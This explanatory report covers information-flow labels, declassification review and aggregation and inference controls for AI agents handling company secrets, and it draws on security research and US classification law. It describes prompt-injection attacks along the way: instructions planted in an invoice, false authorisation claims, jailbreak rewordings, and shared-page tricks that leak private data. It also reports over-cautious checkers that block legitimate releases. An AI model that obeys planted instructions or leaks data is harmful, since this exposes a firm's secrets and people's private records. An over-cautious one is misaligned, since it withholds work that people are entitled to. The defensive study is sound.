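Kim and colleagues ran 17 office tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol, a recent model. They compared FLOWSH with an unrestricted agent and with a simpler system that treats all shell output as secret and untrusted.

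| Measure | Unrestricted | Everything labeled secret | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, with a person approving risky steps | 96.1% | 60.8% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed, with nobody to approve | 94.1% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, with nobody to approve | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with the simpler system is the best evidence here that precise labels are worth the effort. Both systems stopped every attack, but FLOWSH completed far more tasks because it combined only the labels of files a command had opened. The attack test was severe because the researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model once it had read the planted text.

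The results are less informative about keeping secrets from the wrong colleague. The rules allowed an agent to send confidential data anywhere as long as nothing untrusted had influenced it. That blocks planted instructions but not honest mistakes, and it would probably have let Shane Mac's agent post his bank balance to Slack. With nobody to approve requests, FLOWSH completed all 15 runs that used confidential but trusted data, but only six of the 27 that mixed confidential and untrusted data. A firm can remove the exception for trusted data, but Kim and colleagues expect this would lead to more approval requests.

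FLOWSH still gives some files stricter labels than they need. If a command writes a public file and then opens a secret one, FLOWSH labels the public file secret too, because it ignores the order of events within a command. It also assumes that a command reads all of every file it opens.

### Estimating what influenced an answer

Another approach is to let the model read everything and then exclude the passages that didn't affect its answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues in which software identifies the passages that influenced an answer and has the model write the answer again using only those. If the one restricted passage among 40 didn't influence the first answer, the second answer comes from the other 39 and takes their label.

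Only the choice of passages is an estimate. The model that writes the second answer never sees the restricted passage, so a poor choice mostly lowers the answer's quality. However, an agent may have found some of the 39 passages because of the restricted one. If it read the Lyon memo and then searched for data rooms, its selection of the purchase order still reflects what the memo said. FIDES deals with this by giving search results the label of the query that fetched them, and a firm that regenerates answers would need the same rule.

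Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure influence directly. A model represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers. GIF works out how much small random changes to a passage's numbers would shift the probabilities of the model's next word. If U is the random change and Y is the next word, the quantity of interest is their mutual information, I(U; Y), which is how much Y reveals about U. It is zero if the change has no effect. Štorek and colleagues proved that

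I(U; Y) ≤ ½ log det(1 + τM) + o(τ)

Here 1 is the identity matrix, τ sets the size of the changes, the matrix M records how sensitive the next word is to each direction of change, and o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible as τ shrinks. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

In one example, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment. The comment includes a neighbor's name but not the neighbor's address. GIF gives the address an influence of zero, whereas an older method based on the model's attention scores gives it 9%. A label based on GIF could therefore ignore the address.

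Despite the proof, a firm should treat GIF's scores as estimates. The bound applies to tiny changes to a passage, but the firm wants to know what would happen if the passage said something else entirely, such as Leeds instead of Lyon. The researchers also found that a small model could stand in for one 200 times larger with almost no loss of accuracy. GIF then takes little compute to run, but the proof applies to the small model and not to the one that wrote the answer.

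GIF was also weaker at finding leaks than at finding planted instructions. Štorek and colleagues scored it on how often it ranked a run that broke the rules above one that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. At its best setting, GIF averaged 0.91 and 0.92 on two benchmarks of planted instructions, but 0.75 on a benchmark of privacy leaks. With one of the six models, the privacy score was 0.61. The test also specified which words were private, which a firm often wouldn't know. GIF could help a reviewer find the passages behind an answer, but these scores are too low for software to remove a Secret label on its own.

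### Missing, wrong and ignored labels

FIDES, CaMeL, FLOWSH and SPA can guarantee only that software follows existing labels. Most company files have none, so a company must choose how to treat them. One example configuration for FLOWSH treats an unlabeled file as untrusted and readable only by the user. In a company with few labels, that would make nearly every answer private to the person who asked.

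Assuming that unlabeled files are open to everyone is worse. Suppose 2% of passages are restricted, as before, but half of those have lost their labels. An agent reading 40 independent passages would then produce an answer that draws on restricted material and carries no restriction with probability

0.99⁴⁰ − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.22

or more than one time in five.

The access list is a better starting point, since almost every file has one and FIDES and FLOWSH can use it as a label. But a file shared with "Everyone" would still add no restriction, however sensitive it was, so the oversharing that Syskit's survey found would carry over into the labels. *APPA* offers a way to postpone the decision by keeping the label established so far, along with a list of sources whose labels nobody has settled. A firm could let the agent continue working and hold back the answer until someone had dealt with the listed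 sources.

Correct labels don't help if the software ignores them. In February 2026, Microsoft's customers learned that a code error had let Copilot summarize emails marked confidential. The emails were labeled correctly, and no attacker or model error was involved. A firm could look for such faults by planting a few test emails marked confidential and asking its agent about them after every update.

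## Declassification review of what an agent releases

Label creep gives many of an agent's answers a stricter label than they need, so a firm needs some way to release them. This is usually called declassification, but the term covers two different acts.

Declassification can mean lowering the label on an old document because its contents are no longer sensitive. When the invented firm announces its purchase in Lyon, for example, most of the deal memo is no longer secret. Declassification can also mean releasing a new text drawn from sources that are still secret. A week before the announcement, a lawyer on the deal team might have her agent, which has read the memo, email the facilities department to ask for six desks with French keyboards by March. The memo is still sensitive, so a reviewer has to decide whether the email reveals any of it.

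### Old documents

Under Obama's order, officials must declassify information as soon as it stops meeting the standards for classification. Nobody rereads every file to check for this. The order, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore has several procedures that make officials reconsider whether information should stay classified, and a company could copy all of them.

| Procedure | In the American government | In a company |
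|---|---|---|
| Date or event | The original classifier names one at the start, and the default is 10 years | Quarterly results open when the firm announces its earnings |
| Automatic declassification | Historically valuable records open at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has reviewed them | Old budget drafts open to the whole finance department after three years |
| Systematic review | Agencies work through the historical records they exempted from automatic declassification | Owners check each year whether exempted files, such as papers on settled lawsuits, still need protection |
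| Mandatory review | An agency must review a document if someone requests it and describes it well enough to find | An employee asks for a particular file, and its owner has to answer |

An agency head can exempt information from automatic declassification on nine grounds, one of which is that release would expose a human source. Most exempted records are then declassified after 50 years. A person whose request for declassification review is denied can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies.

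An earnings announcement makes only some of a company's numbers public. If the spreadsheet with last quarter's profit also holds next year's forecast, the firm should release the profit figure and keep the forecast restricted. For every label it derives, the software also needs to store the event that ends the restriction. An answer based on both the quarterly results and the Lyon memo should stay restricted until the firm has announced both. Without a stored event, the answer would stay restricted after that until someone noticed it.

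When an agency exempts particular records, it must propose either a date or an "independently verifiable event" for opening them. Companies should be equally strict about events. For instance, their software could check the firm's own website for the earnings release, but it shouldn't rely on the agent's claim that the results are out, because the agent may have read that in a planted email.

Under the order, an unauthorised disclosure doesn't automatically declassify the same information elsewhere. If a newspaper guesses that the firm is buying something in Lyon, the deal folder should stay closed, because an agent that confirmed the story would reveal that the guess was right.

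Under the order, when a record contains several agencies' secrets, the National Declassification Center refers it to each of them. If an agency hasn't decided within a year, its information in the record is automatically declassified. A firm could likewise set a deadline for file owners and clear a file for release if its owner doesn't reply in time, but only if releasing it wouldn't do much harm.

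Deadlines alone don't make a system work. Despite all these procedures, Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute calls American declassification "broken".

### Four questions about a new text

Computer scientists have studied the release of new texts mostly in ordinary programs, many of which have to reveal something about a secret to be useful. A payroll program may publish the average salary. Even a password check reveals a little, because a rejected guess tells an attacker one thing that the password isn't. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the rules for such releases by four questions, which apply equally well to an agent:

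- **What** may the system release? It might give out average pay but no individual salary.
- **Who** controls the release? It might be the head of payroll and not the person asking.
- **Where** in the system can a release happen? The firm might allow it only at a mail gateway that checks every message.
- **When** can it happen? It might have to wait until the board has approved the accounts.

A declassification rule can fail if it limits what the system may release but not who controls the release. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a policy that reveals at most four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The policy doesn't limit who chooses the digits, so an attacker who asks for a different four each time has all 16 after four purchases.

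They also propose that permission for one release must not hide another leak. If the head of payroll approves an email giving the average salary, the approval shouldn't cover a spreadsheet the agent attached.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, give an exact answer to the question of who controls a release. Declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the system releases nor whether it releases anything. They illustrate this with a very short program:

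if x then y := declassify(z)

Here z is secret, y is public and x is either true or false. An attacker who can change x controls whether the secret is released, and one who can copy a different secret into z controls which secret is released. The release is robust if the attacker can do neither. Attacking the system then reveals no more than only watching it, so a reviewer can judge its releases without considering every possible attack.

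A retrieval agent can easily fail this test. The hidden line in the supplier's invoice makes the agent send something, which is like changing x, and selects the executives' itinerary as the content, which is like changing z.

But strict robustness would also block useful work. When a customer emails to ask where her order is, her message comes from outside the firm, yet it determines what the agent tells her. Myers and colleagues found the strict rule too restrictive for many systems, so they added endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted. The firm's software could endorse the customer's order number after confirming that the order is hers. She could then choose which of her orders to hear about, but nothing else in her message could make the agent release more information.

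Researchers have proved that an automatic check of a program's code can guarantee robustness before the program runs. A firm could use such a check on the software around a language model, but not on the model itself. Robustness also doesn't make a release wise, since a program that posts the whole payroll online every morning regardless of what anyone tells it is still robust.

### A second model as reviewer

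A firm can let a fixed rule, a second model or a person decide whether to release what the agent writes. A strict rule would block the email about desks because the agent has read the Lyon memo and the facilities department isn't in the compartment. A second model that compared the email with the memo might notice that French keyboards point to the purchase. A busy person might overlook the keyboards and approve the email because it doesn't mention Lyon.

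FlowSeal, the three-rank system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, uses a second model to check anything the agent writes or sends to a recipient the data's owner hasn't approved. This checker receives only the protected records the agent has read and the exact text the agent is about to release. It answers SAFE or BLOCKED without giving reasons, since the reasons could reveal the records. It doesn't receive the conversation, so an attacker's cover story there can't affect its verdict.

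The researchers tried three attacks that used ordinary requests instead of planted instructions. In one, an outsider asks the agent to clean up a shared page that mixes true and false statements about someone's health. The agent deletes the false statements, so the outsider learns which ones are true even though the agent wrote nothing. The table shows the share of sensitive items that leaked when the agent followed a detailed privacy prompt and when it used FlowSeal.

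| Attack | Privacy prompt | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a section of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Delete false records from a shared page | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Send the request by email and collect the data on a shared page | 43.8% | 2.2% |

FlowSeal also completed more of the harmless tasks, 72.4% against 44.7%. The researchers then removed the checker. When the software blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, only 1.3% of items leaked in the first attack, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. When the software allowed every message, the agent completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the items. The second model's judgement therefore makes the system both usable and fairly safe.

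FlowSeal is too cautious when a release is legitimate. In another test, where the data's owner was willing to consent, only 32.7% of the requested records reached the recipient, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. The checker also misses some reworded secrets, and it could miss a fact that an agent spreads over several messages. The study left out prompt injection, so it doesn't show how the checker would handle a draft containing instructions aimed at the checker.

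### Fixed rules for release

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, leave the final decision to fixed rules. Their system follows sensitive data through a team of agents and holds back actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email outside the firm. It releases the action only if all of these are true:

1. The action is necessary for the assigned task.
2. The task authorises that particular recipient or target.
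3. The action doesn't complete a forbidden path, such as one from a password file to an outside address.

Language models label the request and summarise what each agent has done. They can quote evidence for the three conditions, but a model's explanation can't authorise a release. This division is sensible because an attacker who gets a model to write a convincing excuse gains little. The necessity condition applies need-to-know to sending information, and it is just as hard to judge.

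SafeFlow cut the rate of successful attacks from 69.3% to 12.7% on 440 harmful workflows. It completed about 91% of harmless tasks and had a false alarm rate of 5.9%. The 12.7% covers more than leaked secrets, because the harmful workflows also included dangerous code and harmful web actions.

Dai and colleagues also planted text in retrieved documents to mislead the models inside the defence. The most effective text, a false claim that someone had authorised the action, raised the attack success rate only to 15.4%. Rewording the harmful requests with known tricks for getting past a model's safety training worked better, raising the rate to as much as 32.3%. The defence's rules are fixed, but they act on records that models fill in, so they may not recognise a forbidden path if a model fails to mark a passage as sensitive.

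### Approvals that work only once

A person may have information that no rule or model has, such as that the bank has already heard the news by phone. But the agent might change a message after the person approves it, or treat one approval as permission to send similar messages later.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that sits between agents and their tools and prevents both. Each recipient has a limit on how sensitive the data it receives may be. For some recipients, data above the ordinary level also needs a person's approval. Each approval has a deadline and applies only to one agent, one recipient, the exact content, and specific versions of the source files and their labels.

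Suppose the lawyer approves a progress report for the firm's bank. If the agent then changes a figure, the report no longer matches the version she approved, and she has to approve it again. The approval can be used only once, and the agent can't pass it to another agent. If the system crashes and can't determine whether the report was sent, it treats the approval as used and doesn't resend the report automatically.

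Zhang also separates approving a message from permanently lowering a label. Approving a message leaves the labels on its sources unchanged, so the next message needs its own check. Lowering a label permanently requires a separate power, which the agent can't request through its standard memory tools. A person's approval to share a secret also doesn't make untrusted data trusted, including any instructions planted in it.

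In 33 scripted tasks, the system allowed no unauthorised actions and refused none that it should have allowed, out of 119 in each case. The scripts stood in for a model's decisions, so the results show that the checks work as designed. The tasks didn't test how carefully a person would read each request. The system also doesn't stop the bank from forwarding the report.

### How many reviewers a firm would need

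Suppose a firm's agents write 10,000 answers a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one. That takes

10,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 333 hours

or about 42 people working eight hours a day. At the invented firm, that is more than 1% of the staff. If 0.5% of the answers contain restricted content, there are 50 of them. If reviewers catch 90% of these, five still get out every day, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days.

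The firm doesn't need to review an answer if everyone who will read it is already allowed to open all its sources. Suppose that leaves 500 answers a day to review, including all 50 with restricted content. Two people could then do the work. If they caught 90% of the restricted answers, they would still miss five a day, but they might well catch more, because one in ten of the answers they review would contain restricted content instead of one in 200.

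If the firm doesn't trust its labels enough to do this, a model could screen all 10,000 answers and send the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Suppose the model flags 95% of the restricted answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| Method | Answers people read per day | Full-time reviewers | Restricted answers released per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review every answer | 10,000 | 42 | 5 |
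| People review only answers going to someone who can't open every source | 500 | 2 | 5 |
| People review only answers flagged by a model | 545 | 2 to 3 | about 7 |

With the model, the firm needs about 40 fewer reviewers and leaks roughly two more restricted answers a day. The model misses an average of 2.5 restricted answers a day, and reviewers miss about 4.75 of the 47.5 it flags. Reviewers might miss fewer, because the restricted answers that a model finds are probably also the easiest for people to spot.

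Most firms would accept that tradeoff for ordinary confidential material, but a single leak could ruin the Lyon deal. The firm would do better to keep the Lyon papers out of general answers and have the deal team approve each message that draws on them.

### The Pentagon's automated classifier

The American military has a much larger backlog and hopes to reduce it with AI. On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification within six months, as Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The trial uses the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed.

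In his memo, Feinberg blames the current procedures for incorrect classifications that burden the department's systems, slow innovation and keep other parts of the military from using data. He also argues that the procedures damage public trust by delaying the release of information. In August, the Air Force had complained in a notice to industry of outdated software, high error rates and frequent over-classification. It estimated the department's paper backlog at roughly 140 million pages. At two minutes a page, reviewing them all would take 4.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 2,300 people.

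If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, which until now only designated officials could make. That phrase could mean a database of decisions that officials still make, or software that makes the decisions. Letting software decide would go well beyond SafeFlow, in which a model can supply evidence but can't authorise anything.

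Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling and that most of the information probably isn't very sensitive. But Wallin warned that software could make mistakes faster than people. If it wrongly opened one page in 1,000, it would make 140,000 mistakes in the backlog alone. Wallin also questioned whether the pilot was too short, and worried that an adversary might steal information from allies who would now receive it sooner.

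The department has since moved ahead, and on 24 November Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported that officials wanted to make a growing volume of classified material easier to manage. Wallin raised another danger, that an adversary could work out a secret by piecing together documents that were each safe to release, and faster declassification could make it worse.

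## Collections more sensitive than their parts

The Lyon case is an example of Wallin's worry that someone could piece together a secret from documents that were each safe to release. The agent gathered four records that any finance analyst may read, and together they pointed to the purchase. Security researchers call this aggregation, where a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. It often goes with inference, deducing a restricted fact from information one is allowed to see. *NCSC Technical Report* (Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, 1996), a survey of database security for the American government, treats inference as the weakness and rules about aggregation as one defence against it. The firm can't stop an analyst from drawing conclusions, but it can require more protection for some records when they are combined.

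### Why item labels miss it

Software normally gives an answer the lowest label that dominates the labels of all its sources. If λ(S) is the label that a set of documents really needs, aggregation is the case where

λ({d₁, …, dₙ}) ≻ ℓ(d₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(dₙ)

Here ≻ means "dominates and is not equal to". For the Lyon fragments, the right side is a label that lets in everyone in finance, while the left side includes the Lyon compartment. A program can work out the right side from existing labels, but someone has to judge each set to determine the left side. The files open to an analyst with access to 40,000 of them form about 800 million pairs, not counting larger sets.

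Ashby and colleagues describe a method by T. Y. Lin that reduces the problem to labeling single items. The data's owner lists the smallest dangerous sets of items, meaning those that become safe if any one item is missing, and then restricts at least one item in each set.

Suppose the deal team decides that the executives' trips would reveal the purchase if combined with either the lawyers' bookings or the data room order. The team could break up both combinations by restricting either the trips alone or both the bookings and the order. Restricting the trips is the better choice, because finance could probably manage with the price of each flight and no destination. But this method only breaks up combinations that someone has listed. If the bookings and the order together are enough to reveal the purchase, restricting the trips still leaves it exposed.

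### The rule for compilations

Under Obama's order, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations, officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that meets two conditions:

1. The association meets the ordinary standards for classification.
2. The individual items don't otherwise reveal it.

Only an official with classification authority can apply the ordinary classification standards to a collection, so a derivative classifier can't decide alone that it is more sensitive than its parts. An agent doing the same job shouldn't either. In the Lyon case, the head of the deal team could act as the official. No single record reveals the connection between the records, and the firm would be damaged if that connection leaked.

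In 2008, the Navy told its classifiers to consider classifying compilations because its networks held so much data. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instruction, called the practice disputed and open to misuse, since it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

### Salaries and telephone books

In **data association**, the link between different pieces of information is sensitive. A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be harmless, but the link between a name and a salary is private. **Cardinal aggregation** involves many records of the same kind. One entry in an intelligence agency's telephone book reveals little, but the whole book may show how many people work in each office.

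A database designer can handle data association by putting the link in a separate table with a stricter label. For example, a consulting firm might want to hide which client is paying for which project:

| Table | Contents | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Names and addresses | Internal |
| Projects | Names and schedules | Internal |
| Client-project links | Which client pays for which project | Restricted |

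An agent must read the third table to connect a client with a project, so its answer automatically becomes Restricted. Ashby and colleagues considered this kind of aggregation solvable with existing database techniques. Aggregation is harder to control in email, where an employee may name the client and the project in one sentence, leaving no separate link to restrict.

In cardinal aggregation, there is no link between items that could be given its own label. Ashby and colleagues give the example of faults in a communications network. An attacker learns little from one or two faults, but may learn from a full list that the network temporarily depends on a single connection. Hiding each fault would be impractical because technicians need to know about them. Some researchers considered rules that treat a collection as more sensitive than its items fundamentally unsound, and in 1996 Ashby and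 colleagues still described enforcing such rules as an open research problem.

One partial remedy is to divide the records. Suppose a telephone book has 1,000 entries and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive. The agency could split the book into ten blocks of 100 and let each person open three. But someone who needs five random numbers would find all of them in their permitted blocks only about once in 420 attempts. Four colleagues whose blocks together cover all ten could reassemble the book, and an agent that serves all four through its own account would already have access to all of it.

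The agency could instead withhold the phone book and have an operator give out one number at a time. A human operator would notice a caller who asked for hundreds, but an AI agent could answer all those requests in minutes unless its software kept count.

### Quist's case against classifying collections

Arvin Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, argued that officials shouldn't classify mere collections of unclassified items at all. Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, relies on three main premises:

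1. **If the whole is secret, some part must be.** The Energy Department's guides forbid dividing a nuclear secret so that all its pieces are unclassified. If unclassified pieces do reveal a secret together, someone has misjudged at least one of them and should classify it.
2. **An adversary can collect unprotected parts.** Locking up the government's own collection then costs money, protects nothing and damages the credibility of the system.
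3. **Harmless items add up to no harm.** If releasing one unclassified item does no damage, releasing 1,000 does 1,000 × 0 = 0.

The first premise is good advice, and in the Lyon case it leads to the same remedy as Lin's method, restricting the trips. It requires a lot of foresight, though. Quist wanted officials to judge each item as if its reader were an expert who knew everything already released. But the firm may have announced the hiring freeze before anyone planned the purchase, and it can't make the analyst forget the notice.

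The Atomic Energy Commission, which once ran the American nuclear programme, took both sides on whether a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. In 1950 it told a contractor to give files of Secret documents Top Secret protection if someone could combine them to estimate Top Secret information. Quist considered this advice improper. In 1958 the Commission told its classifiers that a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified.

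The third premise is the weakest because it assumes that damage adds up. The network example shows that a full list of faults can do more damage than the sum of what each fault does alone. Quist accepted that items can also do less damage together than their sum. A later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information* assigns 1 unit of damage to a Confidential item and 100 to a Secret item, so 100 different Confidential items should form a Secret collection. But 100 access codes for the same computer shouldn't, because one code does nearly as much damage as all of them. By the same reasoning, items that complete each other can do more damage together than their sum.

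An unclassified item may also do a little damage. Suppose each of 500 items does 0.01 units of damage. An official would reasonably leave each one unclassified, but together they do 5 units, five times as much as a Confidential item.

Quist thought the 100-item rule was sound in theory but too awkward to use. An employee cleared only for Confidential material might read one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then hold a Secret collection without the clearance for it. An agent would reach the limit much sooner. If it read 40 different Confidential passages for each question, it would pass 100 items on the third question.

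### Five hundred missile silos

The later version also describes a puzzle from 1982. Suppose the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the full list of 500 locations is secret. What is the classification of a list of 23 locations, or of 499?

A list of 499 locations is about as useful to an enemy as a list of 500, so the limit has to be lower. But wherever officials set it, someone whose list is just below the limit can add one more location from public information. Quist mentions real guides that restricted any "substantially complete" list of certain equipment at a site, a phrase that could mean 75% or 99%. Choosing a percentage is an original classification decision, which most people who use the guides have no authority to make. A firm that tells its agent never to give out a "substantially complete" customer list has the same problem, and the agent may use a different percentage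 each time.

A limit can be useful even if there is no natural place to set it. If damage grows gradually with the number of locations disclosed, a limit of 50 prevents most of it, even though disclosing 51 would be hardly worse. A more serious problem is that someone could get around the limit by asking for ten lists of 50.

Quist proposes classifying enough individual items that the rest are too few to be dangerous together. The Atomic Energy Commission gave similar advice in 1959 about production and shipping records. If 23 silo locations were harmless together and 24 were not, the government would have to classify 477 of the 500. That would work, but it would also hide nearly every location from people who need only one.

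### Taylor v. Department of the Army

An American court faced a similar question after a newspaper reporter named Taylor used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records, to ask the Army for ratings of its 168 major combat units. An Army regulation said the ratings for a single unit were unclassified, but the Army refused to release the full set because it could reveal the country's overall military capability.

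The trial court ordered the Army to release the ratings. It reasoned, much like Quist, that different people could each ask for one unit's ratings. The Army replied that it would notice such an attempt very early and refuse. The appeals court sided with the Army in 1982. It gave the Army's sworn statements "the utmost deference", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1982).

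Quist didn't think the ruling undermined the argument. In Quist's reading, the judges relied mostly on the Army's assurance that it had always treated the ratings as classified. Right after refusing the request, the Army had changed its regulation to make even one unit's ratings Confidential, as Quist recommends in the first premise.

The ruling is weak evidence that the Army judged the danger correctly, because the judges largely took the Army's word for it. The ruling is more useful for assessing Quist's second premise, because someone can collect unprotected parts only if whoever holds them keeps releasing them, and the Army said it would stop.

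### Mosaic theory and its critics

In American law, mosaic theory is the view that harmless pieces of information can form a harmful whole. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, traced part of the theory's history in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019). In 1980, the court had compared pieces of intelligence to jigsaw pieces, which can help complete the picture even if they seem unimportant alone. In 1982, the FBI's director described Operation Mosaic, a test of how people might combine released records with other releases, or with what they already knew, to learn about the bureau's sources and investigations.

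Few critics deny that a collection can be more sensitive than its parts. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact but notes that people usually offer it as an argument. The legal scholar David Pozen also considers it essentially valid, but his 2005 article, introduced in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*, objects that agencies and courts have applied it in ways nobody can disprove. An agency can always say that a dull document might reveal something sensitive when combined with others, and a judge who hasn't seen the others can hardly check. Charles Davis, who has studied government secrecy for two decades, similarly told Defense Media Network that the theory is ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything the government calls dangerous.

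Courts have set some limits. In *Shapiro v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2016), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the FBI wanted to withhold 25 years of notes on how its staff had searched for investigative files. In rare cases the law lets the FBI act as if a file doesn't exist, and the bureau feared that releasing all the other notes would expose those cases. In one year, the Justice Department had used this power in 145 of more than 60,000 requests.

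The judge ruled against the FBI. When an agency judges the harm of releasing a document, it may consider how that document would combine with others. But it may not withhold records it admits are unprotected in order to build a "haystack" around the few that are protected.

A firm has no such legal duty to its finance analysts, but it could use the same test. Before it hides every travel record to protect a few trips to Lyon, someone should have to say which records are dangerous together and what they would reveal. The FBI's fear was also reasonable, because the gaps might attract attention if the firm hid only the trips to Lyon. It would do better to hide the destinations of all executive travel.

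### What an agent adds to a collection

Quist's argument covers only mere collections, such as an alphabetical directory or a table of road distances, which a clerk could put together without knowing the subject. If a compiler comments on the items or uses expert judgement to choose them, the result contains new information. Officials should then classify it if the new information is secret in itself, or if associating the new information with the old makes either secret.

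By this standard, a folder holding the four Lyon records is a mere collection if someone copied them there along with everything else from finance. But if an agent writes that hiring has probably stopped because the firm is buying a company in Lyon, that sentence is new information and needs the Lyon label, even though none of its sources has one.

The agent may add information even if it writes no sentence of its own. Suppose it answers the analyst's question about the hiring freeze with links to the other three records. There are more than 100 million billion ways to choose four files from 40,000, and the agent's selection shows her that these four belong together. That selection can have the same effect as expertise in Quist's sense, even though a search program has no such expertise.

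The order of a list can also reveal information. In 1978 a court let the National Security Council withhold a chronological list of its policy papers, including the unclassified titles. The government had argued that the list would show foreign analysts how American policy responded to world events. The court left open whether the council would have to release the unclassified titles in scrambled order. Agents often sort results by date, and a timeline of lawyers' visits, flights and a hiring freeze is stronger evidence of a deal than the same records in random order.

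The fact that a list is complete can also be sensitive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance allows officials to classify the fact that a compilation is complete for its purpose. If an agent lists 12 suppliers and adds that there are no others, a rival learns more than it would from the names alone. A firm should therefore consider both the labels on the sources and the finished answer, including its selection, order and claims about what it covers.

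### When compiling costs almost nothing

Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could produce for itself, so that the adversary has to spend effort producing it. During the Manhattan Project, officials used 15 person-years of work as a guideline when they considered declassifying information. Quist decided against extending this protection to collections that take a lot of work to compile, because the principle covers work that needs scientific skill and merely compiling information takes only patience. Most courts also ignore the labour of compiling when they decide whether copyright protects a collection.

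The Lyon case would not have met the guideline anyway, because the analyst would need 1,333 hours to read all her files by hand, which is only about 4% of 15 person-years.

Quist's conclusion is stronger for public information when agents can compile it quickly. If a rival's agent can collect the firm's job advertisements and press releases in minutes, the firm gains almost no time by restricting access to its own collection.

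Inside the firm, the effort of searching used to protect unlabeled records, but an agent removes that effort. In 1991, Quist made the cautious assumption that an expert reader would know all the related material. An analyst with an agent now comes close to being that reader, so labels that were adequate for single records may be too low.

### Employees instead of outside adversaries

Quist had in mind a foreign government that could gather unclassified documents without anyone noticing. The government that holds such documents doesn't lock them up or control who reads them, which was another of Quist's reasons for not classifying a collection of them. But the firm's access lists limit who can read the Lyon records, and each of the agent's lookups goes through the firm's software, which can record or refuse it. The second premise is therefore much weaker inside a company, except for material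 that has already left it.

Ashby and colleagues consider insiders the main threat in aggregation because they already have legitimate access to some of the data. But the analyst meant no harm and only wanted to know why hiring had stopped. If the firm keeps the agent from combining the four records, she can still open each system by hand, but she would first have to suspect a purchase. The restriction therefore protects the secret from accidental discovery, though a determined employee could still collect the pieces.

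The firm should still start with Quist's first premise and look for a part it can hide easily. For instance, its law firm could order the data room so that the purchase never appears in the finance records. For the parts that have to stay open, the deal team could then write a compilation rule that lists the combinations an agent may show only to people in the Lyon compartment.

The list of sensitive combinations would itself be secret. Anyone who read that flights to Lyon are sensitive when combined with lawyers' bookings could guess most of the secret without seeing the records. Ashby and colleagues similarly warn that database views with special labels can draw attention to the collection they protect. The firm would have to keep the list in the Lyon compartment, where most of the people who maintain the agent couldn't see it.

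## Restricted facts deduced from permitted fragments

A compilation rule protects only the combinations that the deal team has thought of. An analyst or an agent can still deduce the purchase from records that nobody listed, even though no document open to finance mentions it.

Ashby and colleagues distinguish inference from direct disclosure, in which a system shows someone a restricted fact. If the agent quotes the deal memo to the analyst, a control has failed and the firm can repair it, but no control has failed if she deduces the purchase from a hiring freeze and a software order. She may also be wrong, since people who infer a secret are often unsure of it. Aggregation starts when someone decides that a collection needs more protection than its items, usually because they fear an inference. Inference can happen without that decision, and even if the firm's systems don't store the secret,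 so the analyst could reach the same conclusion if the deal team kept its memo on paper.

### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

An inference channel is a way to infer a restricted fact from permitted information. Ashby and colleagues describe three types, which researchers at SRI distinguished by how strongly the permitted information supports the conclusion.

In a deductive channel, the restricted fact follows by logic alone. Suppose the firm hides individual salaries but lets managers ask for averages. If the ten people in a team earn €52,000 on average, and the nine apart from Marc earn €50,000 on average, then Marc earns

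10 × €52,000 − 9 × €50,000 = €70,000

In an abductive channel, a reader can deduce the restricted fact only by assuming something that no record confirms. Suppose the firm's plan to leave Leeds is secret, but a reader can see that the lease on its office there ends in June and that a removals company is booked for the last week of that month. The plan follows from these records only if the firm hasn't rented another building in the city. A reader who finds that assumption plausible will deduce the plan.

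A probabilistic channel makes the restricted fact more likely without proving it, and it becomes a problem once the likelihood exceeds the limit the firm accepts. The Lyon fragments form a channel of this type, because each could have an innocent explanation.

A firm can use a program to search a payroll database for sets of averages that reveal a salary. But someone has to guess which assumptions a reader might make about Leeds, and someone has to choose the acceptable limit for Lyon.

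### Knowledge from outside the records

Early database researchers often simplified the problem with a closed-world assumption. Dorothy Denning and many others counted an inference only if both the evidence and the conclusion were in the database. A program could then, in principle, search the stored facts and find every way to deduce a restricted fact from permitted ones.

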